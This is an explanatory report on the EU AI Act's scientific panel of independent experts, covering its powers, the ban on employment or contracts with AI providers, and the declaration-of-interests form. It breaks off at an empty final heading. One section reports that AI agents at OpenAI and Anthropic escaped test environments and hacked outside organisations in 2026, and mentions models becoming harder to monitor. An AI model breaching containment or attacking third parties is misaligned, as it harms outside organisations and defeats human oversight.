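# Independence rules for the EU AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts

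## The scientific panel and its powers

The scientific panel of independent experts is an EU advisory body of up to 60 members that helps the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is the panel's legal basis. The Act dates from June 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended it in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the implementing regulation, sets detailed rules for the panel. The first 60 members took office in June 2026.

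Every member of the scientific panel must be independent of the companies and other bodies that provide AI. How much this matters depends on what members can see, draft and vote on.

### AI systems and general-purpose AI models

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. An AI system is an application, such as software that ranks job applicants. The legal duties attached to it depend largely on its use, and the strictest apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different systems (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

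*Article 68* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as anyone, including a public authority, who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts the system into service under their own name. The definition applies whether or not users pay.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from a general-purpose AI model's high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market through the model's reach or its harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that a model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, such as its number of parameters, dataset size and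 number of registered users. The provider of a designated model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Office is part of the Commission, so the Act's references to it are legally references to the Commission. The Office's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). This partly explains why the Commission wants 60 outside specialists.

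### Experts and stakeholders

The Commission also takes advice from a second new body, the Advisory Forum, which is easily confused with the panel but exists to represent interests. The European Commission's text of *Article 67* requires its members to be a balanced selection of stakeholders, including industry and start-ups. The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to its *AI Advisory Forum*. The Forum also has five permanent members, which are the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies (FRA, 2026). Only 36 of the 174 represent registered non-profits, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*. In November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair for commercial views, from the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, and one for non-commercial views, from the Center for Democracy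 and Technology Europe, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

An AI company's employee can sit on the Forum to argue the company's case, but cannot sit on the scientific panel. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, may not delegate their responsibilities, and may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. According to the European Commission, most work in academia, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations with links to the public sector.

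### The panel's tasks

Under Article 68(3), in the text that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the panel advises and supports the AI Office. In particular, it is to:

- alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks at Union level from general-purpose AI models;
- contribute to tools and methods for evaluating what models and systems can do, including benchmarks;
- advise on which general-purpose AI models to class as carrying systemic risk;
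- advise on the classification of various general-purpose AI models and systems;
- contribute to other tools and templates;
- support national market surveillance authorities when they ask for it, and support their cross-border work;
- support the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, through which the Commission settles disputes over a national measure against an AI system.

The panel's work for national authorities can concern a recruitment tool or a medical device as well as a large language model. An expert's tie to a company that sells AI systems but no general-purpose AI models can therefore matter, even though those models are the panel's main subject.

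The full panel of 60 never votes on much of this work. For each task the Commission, after consulting the panel's chair, may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. The Commission set no panel-wide voting threshold for ordinary advice in the implementing regulation and left the procedure to the panel's own rules. When the panel advises on classification, three people may therefore write the technical case for or against placing a model in the class with the heaviest duties, although the Commission makes the decision. One member's outside ties could affect that advice much more than they would affect a vote of 60.

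### Qualified alerts

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. The panel has had this power since 2 August 2026, the date of application given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel may add information it has gathered on its own initiative.

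Members can start preparing an alert without an invitation from the AI Office. If at least three members request it, the chair may also ask the panel's secretariat to organise a public hearing with stakeholders to gather evidence.

The panel needs at least a simple majority of its members to issue the alert, a threshold the European Commission justified by the possible consequences for the provider. With all 60 seats filled, a majority is 31. Because the majority is of all members, not just those voting, an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 30 members can stop an alert by withholding their support. A member who stays out of a vote because of a conflict of interest has the same effect, unless the panel's rules of procedure adjust the count. Those rules must also cover voting by silence procedure, in which a proposal ordinarily passes if nobody objects before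 a deadline, so one objection can carry far more weight than in a show of hands.

The AI Office is free to decide whether to act on an alert. An alert can lead to every investigative step in the Act: demands for documents, evaluations of the model, and requests that the provider take measures. An alert on the second ground can also lead to the model being designated as having systemic risk. If the AI Office does act, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel then advise the Commission on the measures.

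A member with a financial stake in the provider under discussion would have reason to argue that the evidence for an alert is too thin, or to vote against it. A member with a stake in a competitor would have reason to support the alert, since it could slow the provider down. Independence from the provider under discussion would address only the first conflict, so the Act requires independence from all providers.

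### Requests for provider documents

Under Article 91(3), the panel may ask the Commission to request information from a provider of a general-purpose AI model, but it cannot itself order a company to hand anything over. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* uses the verb "may", so the Commission can decline. If the Commission makes the request, the provider must answer and risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

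Under the implementing regulation, the rapporteur for a task needs authorisation from at least one third of the panel's members, or 20 out of 60, to request information. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot go ahead without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the provider's trade secrets.

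The lower threshold makes it easier to investigate a model than to issue a warning about it. Twenty members are enough to support a request for evidence even if the other forty oppose it, so a minority with ties to a provider could not block the request by its votes alone.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors, a much smaller group than those who vote, may see the documents. They have access for a limited time and through secure means that the AI Office supplies. Beforehand, the rapporteur must sign a declaration to use the material only for the stated purpose and must describe how the group will keep it confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

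These limits keep trade secrets away from most of the panel, but they also concentrate the risk in two or three people. Confidentiality rules forbid a rapporteur to pass a document to a competitor, but they offer weaker protection if the rapporteur later advises another developer and remembers, for example, how the company tests its models or where its safeguards fail. A rapporteur with ties to the provider under examination could also do damage without leaking anything, by asking for too little information.

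### Evaluations for the Commission

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model after consulting the AI Board, the body in which the member states sit. The evaluation may check a provider's compliance when the documents leave the question open, or investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and *Article 92* expressly includes members of the scientific panel. This power belongs to the Commission. The panel does not vote on it, and a member who accepts an appointment works on the Commission's behalf.

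The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took shape in July, only days before the first enforcement powers were due to begin, lists what evaluators may access. The list includes source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer. Evaluators may receive all the access that the provider gives its own employees, or more. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try. An evaluator who was close to the company could undo that protection by telling it about the tests.

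The Commission can appoint panel members directly to carry out an evaluation, whereas it generally has to find other experts through an open call or a procurement procedure. It must still reassess the panel members' independence. The assessment covers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert also makes a declaration of interests. If the evaluation could impair the expert's impartiality in a task already under way on the panel, the Commission must remove the expert from that task.

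Providers may also submit reasoned observations that an expert does not meet the independence criteria, and the Commission may end the appointment if the observations prove this "manifestly and unequivocally". This right is mainly useful for exposing an expert's ties to a provider's competitors, since a provider has little reason to draw attention to an expert's ties to itself. The Commission has to find those ties on its own.

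### The panel's work so far

The panel's first prominent business concerned security incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

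On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology policy. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The same day, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies.

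After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests, the Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their risk assessment, safety and security practices. Because the first requests were already public on 9 October, the panel's questions probably went into the follow-up requests that Uuk described in November. Those requests also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, one of the subjects of the special meeting.

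Panel members were advising the AI Office on its own requests. The Commission's account does not indicate that the panel made a formal request under Article 91(3), with a rapporteur and the support of 20 members. Still, within five months of the panel's appointment, its members had contributed to the questions that two named providers had to answer.

The panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November in Brussels and online. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics. The members then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Commission reported no qualified alert in its notice of the meeting.

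On 6 December Stanciuc relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Act may not apply, however, because it exempts research activities and the models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this problem in October. If the Commission evaluates the models, it can appoint panel members to do the work, and each company can challenge the independence of those it appoints.

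## The ban on employment and contracts with AI providers

The independence requirement comes from the AI Act and a lower-ranking Commission implementing regulation. Article 68(2)(b) of the Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires each expert to show "independence from any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models, but the Act does not define independence. Article 10(2) of the implementing regulation partly defines it. In the European Commission's English text, an expert may not, at any time during the term of office, be employed by a provider or be in a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

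The Commission's October 2024 draft framed this eligibility condition differently, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The final wording is hard to apply because "provider" covers many organisations that are not usually considered AI companies, and the closing clause means different things in different official languages.

### Independence from "any provider"

The word "any" means that a member with a consultancy contract at one developer cannot keep it by promising not to work on that developer's files. The tie counts whatever the panel is working on. The English version of Article 3(3)(b) of the implementing regulation is slightly less clear, since it refers to providers of "the AI system", as if the panel always had one particular system before it. This is probably a drafting slip, because the provision refers back to Article 68 and the German version, which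 the European Commission (2025) published alongside the English one, has no definite article there.

It is less clear whether independence means anything beyond having no job or contract with a provider. The English text links the general duty to the two prohibitions with "requiring that", which could introduce either a full definition or only a minimum. The Polish text (European Commission, 2025) has "which means that", which suggests a definition. The Italian text (European Commission, 2025) has "consequently", and the German text has only a semicolon.

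Treating the two prohibitions as a minimum is legally safer, because an implementing regulation cannot weaken a condition set by the Act. For example, someone who owned 10% of an AI developer might have no job or contract there, but could hardly demonstrate independence from it.

### Who counts as a provider

Article 10(2) uses "provider" in the Act's sense. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name.

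The definition of a provider has no threshold for size, turnover or risk. An AI system is any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A bank that built its own credit-scoring system can therefore be a provider, as can a retailer that had a recommendation engine made for its web shop.

Universities, ministries and charities mostly meet the definition of a provider by putting a system into service, not by placing it on the market. Placing a system on the market means supplying it on the Union market for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. Putting a system into service doesn't have to be commercial, and includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A university that builds an assistant to answer students' questions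 about enrolment, and runs it under the university's name, meets that test without selling anything. A university that licenses a finished product from a software company and uses it under the vendor's name is only a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the ban does not cover ties to deployers.

The location of the provider's headquarters makes no difference, since the Act covers EU-based and foreign developers alike (Pistillo, 2025). In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, also examines whether a developer that uses a system only internally has put it into service. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws suggest that it means making available. On that reading, a developer's own use in the Union can count as putting the system into service,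 though Pistillo treats the question as open.

A laboratory that has released nothing and uses its systems only outside the Union is apparently not a provider, so a panel member could advise it without breaching Article 10(2). Such a laboratory might compete directly with the companies that the panel examines.

For general-purpose AI models, only placing on the market counts. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is a hundredth of the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* summarises how the Commission identifies the provider when several bodies are involved:

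- If one company builds a model for another, and the other places it on the market, the second company is the provider.
- Uploading a model to a repository leaves the uploader as the provider, and the repository's host does not take over that role.
- If a consortium develops a model, the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts.

Academics often train open models in consortia. The coordinating university may become a provider while its partners do not, so the ban could apply to one researcher but not to another who did the same work.

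Individuals can be providers too. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that when the legislature drafted the Act, it did not have in mind the common academic practice of publishing models and code alongside papers on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Article 10(2) fits individual providers badly, because a member who personally markets an AI tool is a provider but cannot be their own employee or have a contract with themselves. Only the general duty of independence could exclude that person.

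### The research exemptions

Two exemptions keep much academic work outside the Act. Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The legislature wanted to respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research, according to *Recital 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

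Pistillo reads the two exemptions as complementary. Article 2(8) exempts work done before deployment, including deployment inside the developer's own organisation. After deployment, only a system built and used purely for scientific research stays outside the Act. The definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

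Neither exemption mentions the scientific panel, and the definition of "provider" contains no research exception. But a laboratory that makes only exempt systems is probably not a provider "within the meaning of" the Act, because the Act does not apply to those systems. For example, a language model that a linguistics department trains solely for its experiments would not prevent the department's staff from joining the panel.

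The exemptions apply to specific systems or activities and do not give an institution general immunity. Any other AI system remains under the Act even when researchers use it, according to recital 25 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A university with many exempt research models can still be a provider because of one enrolment assistant.

The European Parliament and Council amended other parts of Articles 2 and 3 in July 2026 but did not change the two exemptions, the definition of a provider, or Article 68.

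### Employees, contracts and the term of office

Neither law defines "employee". Under EU employment law, a person is generally an employee if, in practice, they work for pay under someone else's direction. A professor who is on a developer's payroll one day a week is that developer's employee, and remains one during unpaid leave if the contract continues.

"Contractual relationship" is much wider than employment. The text sets no minimum payment or duration and does not require the provider to pay the expert. Consultancy, a paid seat on an advisory board and a patent licence all qualify. On a literal reading, the term also covers anything an expert buys from a provider.

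The prohibition applies "throughout the term of office", which is two years and renewable. It covers a contract signed during the term but not a job that ended before the term began. A member can negotiate for a job at a developer without breaking the rule, although they may have to declare the negotiations as an interest. Article 10(2) contains no waiting period, so a former member can join a developer the day after leaving the panel but is still bound by the duty of confidentiality.

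A member who breaches the ban keeps the seat and the vote until the Commission or the AI Office acts. Under Article 4(2), the Commission "may" dismiss an expert who no longer meets the conditions. Under Article 10(5), the AI Office may take "all appropriate measures", which include dismissal but could also mean telling the member to end the contract.

### "Which could affect their independence"

In the English version of Article 10(2), it is unclear what the final "which" clause refers to. It follows "term of office", which it cannot sensibly describe. It might be a condition, so that a tie disqualifies an expert only if it could affect their independence. But the comma before "which" suggests that the clause explains why the Commission prohibited such ties.

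The German version bars experts from both employment and contracts with AI providers because this could impair their independence ("da dies … beeinträchtigen könnte"). The Italian version also gives a reason. In the Polish version, the corresponding clause grammatically applies only to the contractual relationship. A Polish reader would conclude that employment with a provider always disqualifies an expert, while a contract does so only if it could influence the expert.

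| Meaning of the clause | Employment with a provider | Contract with a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the ban (German, Italian) | Always disqualifies | Always disqualifies |
| Condition on contracts (Polish) | Always disqualifies | Disqualifies if it could affect independence |
| Condition on both ties (possible in English) | Disqualifies if it could affect independence | Disqualifies if it could affect independence |

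All 24 language versions of the regulation have equal authority. Where they diverge, the Court of Justice relies on the purpose and general scheme of the rules rather than following the majority of versions. According to Recital 8 of the implementing regulation, the purpose is to avoid conflicts of interest in the experts' work.

For contracts, that purpose supports a condition. If every contract disqualified an expert, hardly anyone in Europe could serve, since banks, telephone companies and online shops may all be providers. The Commission also pays rapporteurs for tasks that the AI Office requests. If it had become a provider by putting its own AI system into service, which the Act's definitions allow for in the case of Union institutions, any contract for that payment would disqualify the rapporteurs. A court that started from the German text could avoid these results by reading "contractual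 relationship" narrowly, as covering only contracts capable of creating a conflict, which would have the same effect as the Polish rule.

Employment is a harder case. The German, Italian and Polish texts all prohibit it outright, for good reasons. An employer can give instructions, withhold promotion or dismiss, and a flat rule is easy to check. But because "provider" is defined widely, a flat rule would exclude the staff of every university that runs its own AI system. The Commission drew most of the panel's members from academia, and some of their universities presumably run such systems. The Commission therefore seems either to attach a condition to the ban or to interpret "provider" more narrowly. Its practice does not bind the Court, and the wording weighs against it.

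### The call for applications

In June 2025 the European Commission invited experts to apply and told them they must "remain independent of any AI provider" (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). The full conditions are in its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Unlike Article 10(2), the call applies the ban "at the time of expressing interest" as well as throughout the term of office, and it omits the clause about affecting independence. Read literally, it disqualifies any applicant who had any contract with a provider on the day of applying.

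The implementing regulation is binding, and a call for applications cannot amend it. The call still has legal effect at the selection stage, because under Article 3(1) of the regulation the Commission appoints experts using the criteria in the call. Those criteria can be stricter than the regulation requires, but the Commission must apply them equally to all candidates.

For example, an expert might have applied on the last day, 14 September 2025, while working for a developer under a consultancy contract that ended in December. The contract was over by the start of the term on 1 June 2026, so the expert would have satisfied Article 10(2) but not the call, and the Commission would have had grounds to reject the application. If it appointed the expert anyway, a rejected candidate could complain of unequal treatment, but the new member would not be in breach of the regulation.

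Neither document's wording covers the months between application and appointment. An expert could have applied without ties, taken a short contract with an AI provider over the winter and finished it before June. The expert would have had to declare the contract, since the regulation requires an updated declaration before appointment.

Once a member is in office, the regulation governs dismissal. Under the call, the Commission may dismiss members who no longer satisfy "the independence requirements", which must mean those in the Act and the regulation. If the clause in Article 10(2) is a condition, a member whose new contract could not affect their independence would have a good defence. Under the German wording, the same member would have to argue that the rule was not meant to cover that kind of relationship.

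### Six hypothetical cases

In the cases below, each developer is a provider and the tie exists during the term of office unless the description indicates otherwise.

A member who pays a monthly fee for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI, and so does a member who accepted the terms of a free account. The ban should not apply to either, because the company offers the same terms to everyone, the sums are small and the member can cancel. The German and Italian wording and the call literally cover these contracts, but applying them literally would exclude almost everybody. The case is more doubtful when a developer gives the expert something that ordinary customers do not get, such as a large grant of free computing credits or early access to a model, because the expert then has a benefit to lose.

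If a professor's university built the enrolment assistant described above, the professor is employed by a provider and is disqualified under the German, Italian and Polish texts. If the clause is a condition on employment too, the professor can serve, because an enrolment assistant gives nobody a reason to treat a developer of large models leniently. That result is more sensible but harder to draw from the text. The professor's position also depends on facts the professor may not know, such as whether the university commissioned the assistant or only licensed it. In some countries, professors are civil servants and have no employment contract. The German text uses the word "Angestellte", which does not ordinarily include civil servants, although EU law often treats them as workers.

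**A doctoral student on a company grant.** Whether the ban applies depends on who signed the agreement with the provider. If the provider pays the university and the university employs the student, the student has no contract with the provider, and the grant does not trigger the ban. If the student signed a fellowship agreement with the provider, the ban applies on every reading, because the student's income depends on the provider. A student on the provider's payroll is plainly an employee. It is doubtful whether the ban covers three-party agreements between student, university and provider. A student who only acknowledges the university's publication rules in such an agreement has a weaker contractual relationship with the provider than one who promises it results.

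**A former employee who kept shares.** Someone who left a developer before applying is no longer its employee, and Article 10(2) does not mention shares. Ordinary shares held through a broker do not by themselves create the kind of contract with the company that the rule covers, so the bar does not apply, whatever they are worth. But departing employees often have other ties to the company, such as unvested stock options, a severance agreement or a promise not to criticise it. Each of these can be a continuing contract and could affect a member's judgement, so an expert with any of them probably falls under the bar. An expert who has none of them but holds a large number of shares may still fail the Act's general test of independence.

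**An unpaid red-teamer under a confidentiality agreement.** A red-teamer attacks a model to find its weaknesses before others do. Being unpaid does not exempt the red-teamer, because a confidentiality agreement is a contract and Article 10(2) does not require payment. If the agreement is in force, the bar probably applies even if the clause is a condition, because the member might know of a dangerous flaw and be unable to tell the panel, or might fear a lawsuit for doing so. The answer is less certain when the testing is over but the duty of secrecy continues. Testing may last a week while that duty runs for years, so a single session before the term could leave a contractual relationship in place throughout it. A narrow, old agreement about a withdrawn model could hardly affect anyone's independence, and the expert could ask the company for a release.

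The ban does not apply to an expert employed by an institute that has a contract with a developer, unless the institute is itself a provider. Article 10(2) refers to "the expert", members serve in a personal capacity, and only the institute is party to the contract. This holds even if the developer supplies most of the institute's budget and the expert's salary depends on the contract being renewed. The result is less certain if the expert owns the institute or personally signs an undertaking to the developer. If an expert consults for a provider through a one-person company, a court that looked to the purpose of the rule would probably disregard the company.

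### Past jobs, shares and an employer's funding

The declaration form attached to the Commission's call supports this narrow reading of the bar. It has separate questions about past jobs, current investments and research support, including support that went to the expert's institution. According to the form's guidance, a "yes" does not automatically disqualify applicants or limit their participation. That guidance would make no sense if Article 10(2) already excluded everyone with such ties.

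The Commission has written a wider rule for the experts who evaluate models for it. Its checks on them extend to shared ownership and past contracts, while Article 10(2) contains nothing comparable.

The eligibility bar covers legal relationships that exist during the term of office, but not past employment, shares or an employer's funding. It excludes a researcher who receives a small consultancy fee from a developer, but may not exclude a former executive with a fortune in the same company's shares. To exclude the executive, the Commission has to rely on the general duty of independence or find a conflict of interest.

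## The declaration of interests

Experts have to declare many of the ties that the eligibility bar does not cover. Article 10(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires them to declare any interest that may compromise their independence, impartiality and objectivity, or that others may reasonably perceive as doing so. Article 68(4) of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the declaration to be public.

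The European Commission annexed the declaration form to its 2025 call, and applicants had to submit it with a CV and a motivation letter. Anyone who declines to complete the form is ineligible. The Commission also rejects applicants who answer "yes" to a question without giving details.

The questions come from a template based on the European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016), and the Commission did not write the questions with AI in mind. The copy of the Commission's *Standard declaration of interests (DOI) form* for the board of the European Innovation Council has the same eight questions, with the same periods and thresholds. The Commission has another version for working groups on public health, consumer safety and the environment. The use of a template probably explains why the panel's form does not mention ties that are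 common in AI, such as computing credits, employee stock options or early access to unreleased models.

### The form's definitions

Most of the questions concern ties to a "legal entity" or "body" with "an interest in the field of activity of the scientific panel". The form defines its main terms as follows:

- A "legal entity" is any commercial business, industry association, consultancy, research institution or other enterprise whose funding comes significantly from commercial sources. The expert's own business, law office or consultancy counts too.
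- A "body" is a governmental, international or non-profit organisation.
- A "close family member" is a spouse, parent or child. "Spouse" includes a registered partner, and "child" includes the spouse's children from another relationship.

The form gives no percentage for "significantly", so a non-profit institute that earns much of its income by testing developers' models could count as both a "legal entity" and a "body". The form also doesn't define "an interest in the field", which is much broader than "provider" because it can cover a law firm that advises on the AI Act, a campaign group or a ministry. Few people with enough AI expertise to sit on the panel could truthfully answer "no" to every question.

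### The eight questions

| Question | Period | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal representation | Past five years | None |
| 2. Decision-making roles and scientific advisory bodies | Past five years | None |
| 3. Research support to the expert or the expert's research entity | Past five years | None |
| 4. Investments | Current | More than EUR 10,000 in one legal entity, or 5% or more of its votes |
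| 5. Intellectual property | Current | Any right that the panel's work might affect |
| 6. Public statements and positions | Past five years for expert opinions and testimony, no stated limit for positions | None |
| 7. Interests of close family members | No stated limit | Any interest that could be seen as undermining independence |
| 8. Other relevant information | No stated limit | Anything else that could be seen as undermining independence |

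For question 1, experts name each organisation, describe the work, and give the months it began and ended. Consultancy includes advisory work. There is no column for pay, so one paid afternoon can look much the same as a year of consulting at a high daily rate.

The wording of question 1 is also careless. It links paid work to "a natural or legal entity" and unpaid posts to "a legal entity or other body". On a strict reading, an expert would have to declare an unpaid seat at a charity but not a salary from it. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, and at least one expert read a nearly identical question more broadly. In *Standard Declaration of Interests (DOI) Form*, Yeung (2023) declared an ordinary post at the University of Birmingham before advising the EU on the use of AI in science.

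Question 2 covers anyone who took part in an organisation's internal decisions, such as a board member, and anyone who served on a scientific advisory body with a vote on the organisation's outputs. An adviser without a vote can answer "no" but must declare the role under question 1.

Question 3 matters most to academics because it covers support to their employer. Grants, rents, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support all count, however small, and presumably so do free computing credits from a developer. An expert at a small institute has to declare a developer's grant to a colleague even if the expert has never worked on the project.

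At a large university the duty is less clear, because the form does not define "research entity". The panel's version lacks the words "institute or department", which appear in brackets after the term in the version Yeung completed. Without that limit, a law professor might have to declare a developer's gift to the engineering faculty, even if the professor had never heard of the gift. The narrower reading is more workable, since experts sign only to the best of their knowledge. Yeung listed five grants under this question, giving the funder, the dates and a short description of each project, but not the sums, which the form does not require.

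Question 4 covers only current investments, so an expert who sold a large shareholding the week before signing can truthfully answer "no". The 5% test matters mainly for small companies, where a founder's controlling stake may be worth less than EUR 10,000. The answer table has columns for the investment, the company and a description, but none for the value. The Commission gives no method for valuing shares in an unlisted company. The only boxes to tick are "shares" and "other stock", so it is unclear whether stock options count.

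Question 5 covers patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights. For example, a member might own a patent on a method for watermarking AI-generated content, and the patent would become more valuable if the panel recommended that method. A member who owns the copyright in a benchmark could benefit in the same way. The table has no column for licensees, so readers may not learn which companies pay to use a patent.

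The first part of Question 6 covers expert opinions and testimony given for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or judicial process. The second covers any office or position, paid or unpaid, in which the expert "represented interests or defended an opinion" in the panel's field. The five-year limit applies to both parts in Yeung's version but only to the first in the panel's version. Read literally, the panel's version requires an expert to declare a lobbying job from 15 years ago but not a research job at a developer that ended six years ago.

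The second part treats a developer's lobbyist the same way as a campaigner for stricter AI rules. Both have taken positions that might make it harder for them to change their minds, although only the lobbyist necessarily had a financial tie to the developer. Academics may find it hard to tell what counts as defending an opinion. Yeung answered "yes" and mentioned public lectures, media appearances and advice to governments.

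The investment threshold does not apply to question 7. A spouse's job at a developer or a shareholding of EUR 5,000 can count if it could be seen as undermining the expert's independence. Experts need to declare only what they know about. By the time they submit the form, experts must have told the relatives concerned that the Commission will collect and publish the information, and given them the privacy statement. The table has no column for the relative's name or relationship to the expert.

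Question 8 is a catch-all for "any other elements" that could be seen as undermining the expert's independence. The expert answers in free text.

### Declared interests and conflicts of interest

A declared interest is a conflict only if it may compromise the expert's ability to act independently and in the public interest when advising the Commission on the panel's work, or if others may reasonably perceive that it does. Whether an interest is a conflict therefore depends on the task. For example, a grant from a maker of medical imaging software would hardly affect advice on whether a language model can help hackers, but it could well be a conflict if a national authority asked the panel for help with that company's software.

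The "competent Commission departments" review the answers and decide whether a conflict exists. Once experts are in office, the panel's secretariat is responsible for identifying and managing potential conflicts. The AI Office, which ran the selection, provides the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The implementing regulation gives no outside ethics body a role in this process.

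If the Commission finds a conflict, it can refuse to appoint the expert or restrict the expert's work. For ordinary expert groups, the European Commission's *Guidance for filling in the declaration of interests (DOI) form* also allows appointing the person as a stakeholder representative. The panel's guidance omits this option because the panel has no seats for stakeholder representatives.

The AI Office checks applications against public information, such as publications, mainly to analyse potential conflicts of interest. It can also ask applicants for more documents. These checks can reveal a company affiliation on a paper, a grant in its acknowledgements or a job on a professional profile. They are unlikely to reveal a private shareholding or talks about a future job.

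The Commission does not mention checking bank or brokerage records, and it names only the expert as a source of information about relatives. For interests that leave no public trace, it relies on the expert's signed statement "on my honour" that the form is true and complete to the best of their knowledge.

### Updating the declaration

Experts must update their declarations before they join the panel or its reserve list. For the first members, the original answers could have been more than eight months old by the start of the term. After joining, experts must update the declaration whenever their circumstances change. The signed statement commits them to notify the Commission promptly of changes, expressly including "upcoming activities", and to complete a new form. The AI Office can also dismiss an expert who breaches these duties.

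Members do not have to renew their declarations each year, so an old form on the website may belong to a member whose circumstances have not changed or to one who has forgotten to report a change.

Members can easily miss some changes that they have to declare. If a member's shares rise in value from EUR 8,000 to above EUR 10,000, the answer to question 4 becomes "yes", even if the member has not bought any more. Under question 3, members must also update their declaration when a developer gives their institute a new grant, even if a different team receives the money. Members therefore have to follow share prices and their employer's funding, and the Commission does not help them with either.

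### Publication

The secretariat must publish the declarations and CVs of appointed experts "without undue delay". The European Commission's web page for the panel links to a single PDF with the members' biographies and declarations. Article 12 of the implementing regulation, which sets out what the secretariat must publish, does not mention the Commission's assessment of the declarations. Readers can see what a member declared but not whether the Commission considered it a conflict.

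According to the privacy statement, the Commission publishes the forms so that the public can scrutinise them and have confidence in the experts' independence. The Commission also promises technical measures to signal to search engines that the forms should not appear in search results. Someone who searches for a member's name together with a developer's name may therefore not find the declaration unless they already know about the panel's page. This is a small obstacle for journalists who follow the AI Act but a larger one for everyone else. The measures also give some protection to relatives whose details appear on a form.

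The Commission commits to publishing an expert's declaration form only while the expert is a member, and the AI Office keeps the data for the panel's term of office. If a member resigns after helping to write an opinion, the declaration may no longer be public while the AI Office is still using the opinion. The regulation does not require the declarations of rejected applicants or people on the reserve list to be published.

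### Example: a former employee of a developer

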